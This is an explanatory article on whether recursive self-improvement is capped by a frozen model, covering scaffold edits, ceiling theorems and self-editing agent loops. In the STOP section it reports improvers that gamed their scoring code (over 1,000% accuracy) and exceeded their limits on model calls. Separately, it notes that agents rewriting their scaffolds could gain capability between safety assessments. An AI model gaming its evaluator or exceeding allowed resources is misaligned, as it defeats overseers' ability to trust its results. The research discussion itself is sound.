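# Is recursive self-improvement limited by the model that runs it? Frozen models, weight updates and learned optimisers

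## What the dispute is about: loops, levels and three meanings of "limited"

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improved version is better than its predecessor at making the next improvement. The mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that outdoes even the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

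The argument also needs the premise that each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design a successor. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, as Yampolskiy reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). If improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them, the machines keep improving, but by less each time.

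As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, Good's argument is about feedback in technological development, and the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together. The argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. In a successor loop, AI systems help to design and train the next model, which then takes over their work. But "recursive self-improvement" now also refers to much smaller loops, in which an existing model rewrites the software around it. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) lists several such systems.

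Public discussion also defines recursive self-improvement by autonomy. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) ties the term to the growing capacity of AI systems to write code without supervision. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) describes a threshold beyond which AI systems could improve themselves without human intervention. But autonomy is separate from recursion. A fully automated laboratory could make smaller gains each month, while a team of people and AI agents could get steadily better at building AI.

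### A coding agent at work

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model is a neural network, and training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it does with any given input. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is everything around the model that can change without retraining: prompts, tools, memory, tests and the code that controls the loop.

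Suppose the agent receives a bug report. The model drafts a patch, the scaffold runs the project's tests, and one test fails. A second patch also fails, because an earlier test left behind files that interfere with a later one. The agent then writes and saves a script that runs each test separately, which lets it check patches in later rounds that it could not check before. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) uses a script of this kind to show how an agent might become able to do more while its model stays the same. It compares the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands do more, but no rearrangement of the workshop makes them more dexterous. A loop that changes only the scaffold is a frozen-model loop.

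The test suite in this example is the verifier, which is whatever a loop uses to check whether an output is good. Other loops use a proof checker, a physical measurement or another model. A loop can only improve by its verifier's standard, so an agent with a faulty test suite gets better at passing faulty tests.

Training changes the model's weights. A program runs the model on examples, measures the error, and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. Suppose one weight is 0.50 and the error rises at a rate of 2 units per unit increase in that weight. With a step size of 0.01, the simplest rule subtracts 0.01 × 2, which moves the weight to 0.48. The program adjusts all the other weights, often billions of them, in the same step, then repeats the process on new examples.

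The rule that turns gradients into weight changes is an optimiser. The agent with its script is also an optimiser, in the broad sense that it improves a system, but it has to propose an edit and test it because it has no gradient to show how the test results would respond to every possible edit at once. Both kinds of optimiser can use the verifier, since a passed test can justify keeping a script or supply the reward in a training run.

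### Answers, systems and improvers

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

where *X* is the thing that changes, *Φ* is the feedback, and *I* is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The subscript *k* counts the versions. Three levels of self-improvement differ in what stands in the place of *X*.

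When *X* is an answer, the agent repairs its patch and the benefit ends with the task. When *X* is the system that answers, the benefit lasts because the test-isolation script stays in the scaffold or a training run produces new weights. When *X* is the improver itself, the agent rewrites the routine it uses to choose which tools to build and which edits to keep, and later rounds use the new routine. Yampolskiy reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that reaches this last level and "gets better at getting better".

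Applying a program to itself is not enough for recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. When its makers apply it to its own source code, it speeds up by perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the next and, after a few more, not at all.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of the subject in robotics, rejects any fixed match between levels of self-improvement and the components that change. Changing the weights therefore doesn't automatically count as a higher level than changing the scaffold. A robot that retrains on its failed grasps has new weights but may have the same improver as before. An agent can change its improver without changing its weights, by rewriting its own improvement routine.

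Testing whether an improver has improved requires giving the old and new versions the same starting system, the same budget and fresh problems. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a control in which the rest of the system improves while the improver stays the same. Few such comparisons exist. Liu and colleagues describe one on a system called MetaRSI-v1, where an updated improver produced a gain of 7.2 points in the second round, against 4.9 for the original. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, but the gains shrank from round to round for both. In another comparison, on a system called AIDE², the two improvers finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show whether the improver had got better. There is therefore some evidence, in one setting, that an improver got better, but its gains did not accelerate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*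 (2026) concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's strong form of recursive self-improvement.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, draw a different line. They sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its training, its evaluator or the research process) and by whether a person reviews each change, audits the results, or plays no part. The division that matters most to them concerns the evaluator:

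- **Bounded self-refinement** improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. It converges.
- **Open-ended recursive self-improvement** also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. In principle it can diverge.

Nearly all the surveyed papers study bounded self-refinement, although the sample leaves out work that the leading laboratories do not publish. An agent can rewrite its own improver and still count as bounded if every version is evaluated on the same test suite, because the standard for judging improvement stays fixed.

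### What "limited" can mean

Someone who calls these loops limited may mean that the gains shrink to zero, that the current model fixes where they stop, or that the loop never accelerates. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another, and some arithmetic shows how much they differ.

Suppose the first round adds 10 points on a scale with no upper end. If each later gain is half the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20 but never exceeds it, however long the loop runs. For a first gain *a* and a ratio *r* between 0 and 1, this limit is *a* / (1 − *r*), here 10 / 0.5. If every round adds 10 points, the total grows linearly. If the gains grow by 10% a round, they run 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total accelerates.

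| Size of each gain | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Same as the previous gain | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 10% larger than the previous gain | 61 | 159 | 573 |

Shrinking gains don't determine how much a loop can achieve. Suppose the first gain is 10. If each later gain is half the one before, the total approaches 20, but if each is 90% of the one before, it approaches 100. The total can also grow without limit. If the gain in round *n* is 10/*n*, the gains shrink toward zero (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), but their total eventually passes any fixed number. It takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass 100.

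Shrinking gains can have several causes. The model may have reached the edge of its ability, the easy bugs may have run out, or the score may be close to its maximum. The claim that the current model fixes the stopping point is a claim about cause. It concerns the reachable set, which is all the changes or solutions a loop could produce with its present means, and the ceiling, which is the best performance within that set. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues derive a ceiling for frozen weights from explicit assumptions. Such a ceiling could be far above present performance, and it would apply only until a better model arrived.

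A loop that never accelerates may still have no ceiling. If it adds 10 points every round for ever, it eventually reaches any given level. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential, even with models at the core of AI development. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Both still expect large changes or very fast progress from AI.

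The speed of improvement also depends on how long each round takes. If the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months, so equal gains per round would add up to unlimited improvement within that time. Hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that grows, also reaches infinity in finite time in theory. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues trace the application of this idea to AI self-improvement back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. They add that in finite natural systems, friction typically slows such growth into an S-shaped curve well before that point, and that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for automated AI research.

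### Three ways to reach the gradients

Much of the dispute turns on whether a loop "reaches gradient-based updating", and that phrase is ambiguous as well.

It can mean that an agent prepares data, chooses settings, starts a training run, reads the results and decides whether to keep the new weights. Chen and colleagues describe a system called A-Evolve-Training that did this for a model of 30 billion weights, over four rounds and several weeks, with no human in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. An agent can do all this without changing the human-written rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the model it trains need not be the one it runs on.

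It can mean that gradients tune the learning rule itself. The step size in the earlier example was 0.01. A program can train a model for a while with that setting, measure how good the model has become, calculate how the result would have differed with a slightly larger step, and adjust the step size accordingly. This calculation gives a meta-gradient, and the same method can tune rules with many settings. It is a form of meta-optimisation, which Genewein and colleagues mention as a possible source of better update rules and more capability per unit of compute. Meta-optimisation can also work without gradients, for example when an agent rewrites the code of the learning rule and keeps whichever version trains the best model.

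It can also mean that a network rewrites its own weights as it runs. The nearest established practice is test-time training, which changes the weights during use in response to the current query or session. An ordinary optimiser outside the network usually computes these changes, whereas in strict self-rewriting the network would compute them itself.

These arrangements remove different obstacles. Training runs remove any limit that comes from frozen weights, but not one that comes from the learning rule. Meta-gradients adjust the learning rule, but they depend on the verifier just as much, because the result of learning has to be measured before a gradient can be calculated. A network that rewrites its weights in use does not have to wait for the next training run, but the changes may make it worse.

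### The two positions

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which excludes programs such as AlphaGo that are superhuman in only one domain. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They use "artificial general intelligence" for a system at the level of a median individual on most cognitive tasks. A self-improvement loop could therefore produce a better programmer than any living person and still be far from superintelligence.

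Those who expect the loop to stall argue that a scaffold draws out ability the model already has. Better prompts, tools and memory bring the system closer to what its weights allow, and then the gains stop. Chen and colleagues survey sceptical work that gives further reasons, which also apply to training. Models that train on their own output without an external signal tend to degrade. Compute and physical constraints may prevent runaway improvement even where the signal is good, and current systems are poor at choosing which research problems are worth pursuing. The AI researcher François Chollet has objected more generally that intelligence is always specialised to a situation. A sceptic can accept all of these arguments and still agree that AI speeds up AI research. As Chen and colleagues note, the impossibility results do not limit what self-improving tools can achieve under human direction.

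Those who expect the loop to continue reply that a ceiling set by one model lasts only as long as that model, since AI systems can train a replacement and work on the training methods too. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research suits automation because programs can check so much of it, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Better learning methods also tend to carry over from one domain to another. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation and later proved good at generating images. Patel expects automated AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as that from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and expects superintelligence by 2030. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that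 defining a measure which a system cannot game is most of the work. Genewein and colleagues think the outcome could be anything from an early fizzle to an explosion, but they too regard evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers.

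## The argument that a frozen model sets a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue for a ceiling by combining a fact about bounded scores with an assumption about frozen weights. The fact is that a score can't rise above its maximum, so a student with 85 marks out of 100 can gain at most 15 more, however often they resit the exam. Because this arithmetic holds for any loop, only the assumption about frozen weights connects it to the model.

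### Gains on a bounded scale

Let *V* be a quality score between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests that a program passes. A loop starts from a draft *z*₀ and produces *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on. Suppose round *t* raises the expected quality by at least *η*ₜ, a positive number. The proof that the loop saturates takes two lines:

1. Each round starts where the last one ended, so after *T* rounds E[*V*(*z*_T)] ≥ *V*(*z*₀) + *η*₁ + … + *η*_T, where E is the average over the randomness in the model's output.
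2. Since *V* cannot exceed 1, *η*₁ + … + *η*_T ≤ 1 − *V*(*z*₀) for every *T*, and positive numbers whose sum never passes a fixed limit must shrink toward zero.

A loop that starts at 0.40 has 0.60 left to gain. It can have at most 60 rounds that each add 0.01 or more, and at most 600 that each add 0.001 or more. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this "strict diminishing returns", which is a little too strong because a large gain can still follow a small one, although the gains have to approach zero in the long run.

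Real agents sometimes make a draft worse, and a weaker version of the theorem allows for that. If each round has a 1% chance of missing its promised gain, the probability that ten rounds all deliver their gains is at least 90%. For a hundred rounds, this guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

The same proof works with any lower maximum *B* in place of 1. It is one half of what Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the stationarity dichotomy. The other half covers divergence, in which gains never fall below a fixed size and quality eventually passes any bound. Divergence requires a quality scale with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second, and the saturation proof does not work on such a scale. A loop might still stall because it overfits a fixed set of tests, runs out of useful changes or learns to game its score. These are reasons to expect a plateau, but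 they do not prove that one will occur.

This theorem does not involve the model's weights, so a loop that retrained its model every night would also level off on a test with a top score. A plateau on such a test is therefore weak evidence about frozen models in particular.

### Where the weights come in

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a self-improving system as a pair (*W*, *C*), where *W* is the frozen weights and *C* the scaffold. They then make two assumptions, which they label M1 and M2. M1 is that rewriting *C* can enlarge the reachable set while *W* stays the same. M2 is that there is an ultimate ceiling *V*\*(*W*), such that

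*V*(*z*) ≤ *V*\*(*W*)

for every result *z* that the system can reach with any scaffold the model can construct. Putting *V*\*(*W*) in place of *B* gives the frozen-weight corollary: the total gain is at most *V*\*(*W*) − *V*(*z*₀), and getting past *V*\*(*W*) requires a change to the weights or the architecture.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Gains on a bounded scale add up to at most the room left | Theorem |
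| Gains that never fall below a fixed size pass every bound | Theorem, for a scale with no maximum |
| A new scaffold can enlarge the reachable set (M1) | Assumption |
| An ultimate ceiling *V*\*(*W*) exists (M2) | Assumption |
| The loop levels off at or below *V*\*(*W*) | Follows from M2 |
| Only a change to *W* can raise that ceiling | Follows from M2 |

The team checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but Lean cannot check whether real agents satisfy M1 and M2.

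On a scale from 0 to 1, M2 is close to true by definition, because any set of scores on that scale has a lowest upper limit, which could be 1. M2 is a substantial claim only when *V*\*(*W*) is well below the maximum or the scale has no maximum. M2 also covers only scaffolds that "the model can construct", so a better scaffold written by a person or a stronger model could take the system above *V*\*(*W*). A scaffold with permission to retrain the weights could also do this.

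Some early evidence supports a limit that depends on the model. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the frozen model constrained final performance even when it could rewrite its scaffold, along with the program that edits the scaffold and the strategy behind those edits. Tian, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, found that scaffold changes fixed process failures, such as getting stuck in loops, but left content errors for weight training to address.

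Nobody has measured M1 directly. Exactly when the reachable set grows is also hard to say, because writing a unit test is ordinary reasoning but running it works like acquiring a new tool. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would test one frozen model with no tools, then with the ability to run tests, then with code search, and finally with the ability to write and keep its own tools. At each stage they would measure the share of tasks the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If that share never rose, these scaffolds would not be extending the model's reach.

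### How a loop can jump without a new model

In this example, a loop starts at a quality of 0.40 and gains 0.20 in its first round. Each later gain is half the one before, so the total gain approaches 0.40 and the quality approaches 0.80. The ceiling of the reachable set with the present scaffold is therefore 0.80, while the model's ultimate ceiling *V*\*(*W*) is 0.92.

After the fourth round, the agent builds a new testing tool, like the test-isolation script described earlier, and the ceiling of the reachable set rises to 0.90. Each round still halves the distance to the ceiling.

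| Round | Ceiling of the reachable set | Gain | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| 5, with the new tool | 0.90 | 0.063 | 0.838 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.031 | 0.869 |

Without the tool, the fifth gain would have been about 0.013. With it, the gain is five times as large, even though no weights have changed. Extrapolating from the first four rounds would have given a final quality of 0.80, which the loop passes in round 5.

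The jump is consistent with the corollary. At the end of round 4 the loop could gain at most 0.92 − 0.775 = 0.145 more, whatever tools it built. With the testing tool in place, further tools can raise the ceiling of the reachable set by only another 0.02. Improvement can also level off while the reachable set keeps growing. If each new tool raised the ceiling by half as much as the last, from 0.80 to 0.85, then to 0.875, and so on, the loop would level off at 0.90.

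Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply this to safety testing. AI companies already test their models with good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new assessments around training events. A deployed agent that rewrites its scaffold between two assessments could become more capable without triggering a new one.

### Why more agents do not raise the ceiling

An agent that has stalled can be joined by others. Suppose *k* copies of the model work under different scaffolds *C*₁, …, *C*ₖ, and a coordinator keeps the best answer. If worker *i* has the ceiling *V*\*(*W*, *C*ᵢ), the team's ceiling is

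max(*V*\*(*W*, *C*₁), …, *V*\*(*W*, *C*ₖ)).

Two workers with ceilings of 0.80 and 0.85 therefore have a joint ceiling of 0.85. The coordinator selects a ceiling that one worker already had. Consulting all the workers in every round can bring the team to that ceiling sooner but does not raise it.

These ceilings measure a worker's best score on any one task, not its average across tasks. Suppose one worker solves only task A and another solves only task B. Each averages 0.5, while a team of both with a reliable test suite solves both tasks and averages 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because each worker already scores 1 on the task it solves. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that developers should upgrade the model before adding more agents. The theorem does not establish this for anyone who cares about the share of tasks solved, though it may still be good advice. However,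 the team is also a kind of scaffold, so under M2 its average cannot exceed *V*\*(*W*) either.

The coordinator can pick the best answer only if it has a way to recognise it. Otherwise, it can take a majority vote, which can beat every individual worker if they fail on different tasks. Say three workers attempt three tasks, and each fails a different one. Each worker gets two tasks right, but the vote gets all three right because every task has two correct answers and one wrong one. If all three workers fail the same task, the vote fails it too. The vote is right on every task only if fewer than half the workers fail each one.

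Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this condition on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues. Their 30 workers were runs of two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, with three kinds of feedback. At least half the workers failed on 23 of the 55 tasks (42%), and all 30 failed on some tasks. The average worker failed on 35.6% of tasks. If every worker had failed at that rate, independently of the others, at least half would have failed on only about 7% of tasks.

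The vote did slightly worse than the average worker, but the difference was within the margin of error and disappeared when the team looked at each model separately. Voting among similar workers therefore brought no clear benefit. Workers from different companies might have more varied weaknesses, but this experiment could not test that.

A coordinator could also consult the same pool repeatedly, giving more weight to the tasks that still fail, as in the machine-learning method boosting. Let *ε*₀ be the lowest error that any weighted vote of the pool can achieve. If each worker consulted has an error at least *γ* below one half on the reweighted tasks, the process can last at most ln(1/*ε*₀) / (2*γ*²) rounds. With *ε*₀ = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.1, the limit is just under 150 rounds. The limit disappears only if some weighted vote of the pool already gets every task right.

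### The Law of the Stack

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, derives a limit by counting options instead of adding up gains. Bennett defines intelligence as how efficiently a system adapts, measured by how little data and energy it needs. In a computer, a model runs on a software library, the library runs on more basic software, and that software runs on a chip. Each layer limits what the layer above it can do.

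In Bennett's formalism, a layer has a finite vocabulary of conditions it can express. A statement combines some of these conditions. A policy is a statement that constrains the system's behaviour, and its weakness, written |Ext(*π*)|, is the number of statements that add further conditions to it without contradiction. A weak policy allows many such statements, and these become the vocabulary of the next layer up.

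Now suppose the lower policy leaves *n* options open. The next layer's vocabulary then has at most *n* conditions. Each condition can be either in a statement or out of it, so the layer can form at most 2ⁿ statements. This gives what Bennett calls the Law of the Stack:

*ε* + |*O*| ≤ 2^|Ext(*π*)|

Here |*O*| is the number of correct outputs for the upper layer's task. The utility *ε* is the number of options that the weakest correct policy leaves open, minus |*O*|. A lower policy with three options caps the left side at 8, and one with ten caps it at 1,024. The cap is therefore fixed if the lower layer cannot change.

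If the frozen weights are the lower layer and the scaffold is the upper one, the law puts a finite limit on how far the scaffold can adapt. This goes beyond Bennett's own example, in which the chip and its instruction set are fixed and the model's parameters are part of what adapts. That difference weakens the law as an argument about weights, because a loop that retrains its model still runs on a fixed chip and so is limited too.

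The bound can also be enormous. A lower policy that leaves 100 options open allows about 10³⁰ statements above it. Exceeding the old cap requires more options below, but adding them does not guarantee any improvement. The law limits the number of options, not the quality of results. Bennett applies the claim to the efficiency of today's mostly fixed systems, not to all possible AI.

### A frozen model that can run any program

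Neither argument shows how high the ceiling is, and a result from computer science suggests that it could be very high. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program described on its tape. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that a frozen language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, can also run any program when it has an external memory.

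In this construction, a simple program fetches a prompt from memory and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape. The model's output specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which prompt to fetch next. The program stores the result and repeats the cycle. For example, when the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves right and goes to state B.

Schuurmans chose a machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. One state works the same way for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases to check. With randomness turned off, the model gave the correct output in all 29. Every step of every computation is one of these cases, so the simulation is exact however long it runs. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that this result depends on external programs to manage the memory. It argues that a model can be universal through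 ordinary text generation, in which the model's output becomes part of its next input.

Such a system could run a program that trains a different neural network. Given enough time and memory, the frozen model could work through the arithmetic of the training run, store the new weights as data, and then run the new network step by step, all without changing its own weights. If *V*\*(*W*) covered every possible scaffold, it would be the same for every model that can carry out those 29 steps, so the weights would hardly matter. A coding agent has an easier route, because it can write a training program and let an ordinary computer run it.

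Viriyasuthee (2026) proves in *Computability of Agentic Systems* that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states. With an external memory that it can freely extend and revise, the model can compute anything a Turing machine can. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a frozen model sets a ceiling on what is computable. It also supports M1, since external memory enlarges what the same weights can compute.

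Many agents fall between these extremes. Viriyasuthee shows that a common design, which divides a task into subtasks and cannot revise its earlier steps, is equivalent to a machine whose only unlimited memory is a stack. It can run some programs that a finite-state machine cannot, but not all programs. If it can also look up its own earlier results in the right way, it can run any program. This lookup also reduces the time required for a computation with *N* interdependent steps from the order of 2ᴺ to the order of *N*² log *N*. At *N* = 30, 2ᴺ is more than a billion.

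But M2 concerns the scaffolds that the model can construct, and here a person constructed the scaffold. Schuurmans found the model's behaviour brittle, had to engineer the prompts, and could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". Some other models failed altogether. Universality guarantees that the system can run a good program once it has one, but not that it can find one. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of 1,000 bits, so no loop could search them blindly.

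### What the model can find and check

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, treat reachability as a probability. Let *P* be the chance that one attempt by the agent produces a scaffold change that fixes enough failures without disturbing too much of what already works. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *P*)ᴺ.

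If *P* is 1%, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. If *P* is one in a million, it is about 0.01%. Either change could be found in principle, but a modest number of attempts is likely to find only the first.

The frozen weights matter here because they affect *P*. A stronger model might need fewer attempts. However, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) found that weak and strong models wrote scaffold updates of similar value, though the weak models gained little from using them.

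The loop also has to recognise a good change, and its method of checking can create a ceiling of its own. Cai and colleagues first analyse a cautious rule that sets an allowance *δ* for changes in performance on tasks that already work, and treats the whole allowance as a possible loss. Let *Z* be the agent's failure rate and *e* the combined measurement error. The rule can approve further improvement only while the agent's average score is below

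1 − (1 − *Z*)*δ* − *e*.

With *Z* = 0.2, *δ* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.02, approvals stop at a score of 0.94, though better changes may still exist and the model may have proposed them. A rule that measures what each candidate actually loses can approve improvements beyond that point. The plateau at 0.94 would look like a limit of the model, but a better checking rule would remove it without any change to the weights.

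Checking a change also takes more test runs as the score nears perfect. If *u* is the distance to a perfect score, any remaining gain is at most *u*, and the loop must tell it apart from a small loss. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of test runs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/*u*, so cutting the distance from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this minimum tenfold. In their test on data-science problems, 26% to 39% of proposed changes met the target on a separate set of tasks, but only 2 of 288 passed the original validation.

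The practical ceiling therefore depends on the weights, the budget and the verifier together. It can rise when computing gets cheaper or someone writes better tests, even if the model stays the same. The frozen-weight argument does show that, if M2 holds, scaffold changes alone cannot keep improving a system forever on the chosen measure. It does not give a value for *V*\*(*W*), and the 0.92 in the example was invented.

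## What loops around a frozen model have achieved

Since 2023, several research teams have built loops that rewrite the software around a fixed language model. The gains can be large. One coding agent went from solving 20% of its test problems to 50%, with no change to the model. But progress levelled off, in one case after one or two successful edits and in another within a few hundred attempts. The frozen-weight argument predicts such plateaus, but so do several more mundane explanations. To tell them apart, it helps to know what each loop could edit, what stayed fixed, who scored the results, and whether the gains carried over to unseen tasks.

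### A program that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code, asks a language model for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can take itself as input. Each round produces a new improver:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

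Here *L* is the frozen model and *û* is the scoring function, which runs an improver on practice tasks and averages the quality of the resulting code. The loop could edit any part of the improver, but the researchers fixed the model, the tasks and the scoring.

The main practice task used strings of ten bits, each labelled by whether a hidden set of positions contained an odd number of ones. Some labels were wrong, and the program had to predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on fresh puzzles started at about 61% and rose over the first one to three rounds. GPT-4 mostly proposed search strategies, such as keeping a list of the best attempts so far and building on them.

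Zelikman and colleagues also tested a good improver from the fourth round on five new tasks, and it beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on random 3-SAT logic puzzles, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

Weaker models could not sustain the improvement. With GPT-3.5, only three of 25 runs gained 3% or more, and the average score fell from round to round. Some of its ideas, such as replacing random bits of text with a small probability per line, did little damage to a short solution but broke the longer improver. Mixtral, an open model, also got worse, though more slowly, because most of its edits were harmless changes to wording and documentation. The starting score did not predict which model could improve its own scaffold. GPT-3.5 started ahead of GPT-4, at 65%, because GPT-4's more ambitious solutions often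 ran out of time.

In one run, the measured accuracy was more than 1,000%. The scoring code counted matches between predictions and correct answers, and a new improver had returned the predictions in an array of the wrong shape. If the predictions form a column and the answers a row, for example, the software compares every prediction with every answer, and the matches can outnumber the questions. In other runs, programs that exceeded their limits on model calls scored better than those that didn't, so the loop kept them until the researchers enforced the limits.

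### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In STOP, the improver and the code it practises on are separate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic agent, so the Darwin version makes the change and measures the result. It repeats four steps:

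1. A selection rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which gives a new agent.
4. The benchmark scores the new agent, which joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The first agent ran on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It solved 20.0% of the problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. It had gained more precise editing tools, and it made several attempts at each problem and used another model call to choose between them.

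These problems also guided the search, which inflates the result. A second run, on the multi-language benchmark Polyglot, gives an idea of how much. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems that guided the search, and still more than doubled on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, so the gap between the final scores probably comes from picking the best of many agents on a small sample.

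Zhang and colleagues then removed one component at a time. In one version, the original agent did all the editing, so better agents never edited their successors. Gains came early and then tapered off quickly. Another version had no archive and each agent replaced the one before, so a single bad edit made later improvements harder. The archive helps because a good agent can descend from worse ones. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

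The evolved scaffold also worked with models that had played no part in the search:

| Model running the agent | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score with the original scaffold and the highest with the evolved one. So a model's score with a poor scaffold is a bad predictor of how well it can do without changes to its weights. The weights clearly matter too, since the same scaffold scores 33.0% with one model and 59.5% with another. We can't tell from the table where each model's score would level off, because the search ran with only one of them.

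Gains transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original agent's 20.0%.

A run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. They regard the underlying model as an inherent limit and suggest that a later version of the system could retrain it. Other teams have since changed the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

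### Hyperagents: editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its benchmark tasks and agent editing both being coding tasks, so an agent that scores better should also be better at editing agents. Improvement at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not carry over in this way. The machine also uses a fixed, hand-written step to guide the search for each parent agent's next feature.

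Jenny Zhang, who led that work, later led a project that drops both restrictions. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the program containing both agents, including its own code. The meta agent started with only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The loop could change both agents' prompts, tools, memory and control flow, but not the model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

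On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as its predecessor, although nobody had designed it for coding. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The other tests were further from programming. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In another, it writes a reward function, the formula used to score a simulated four-legged robot during training. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that gets the robot's body as high off the ground as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on test tasks that were not used in the loop.

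| Version | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent does all the editing | 0.000 | 0.213 |
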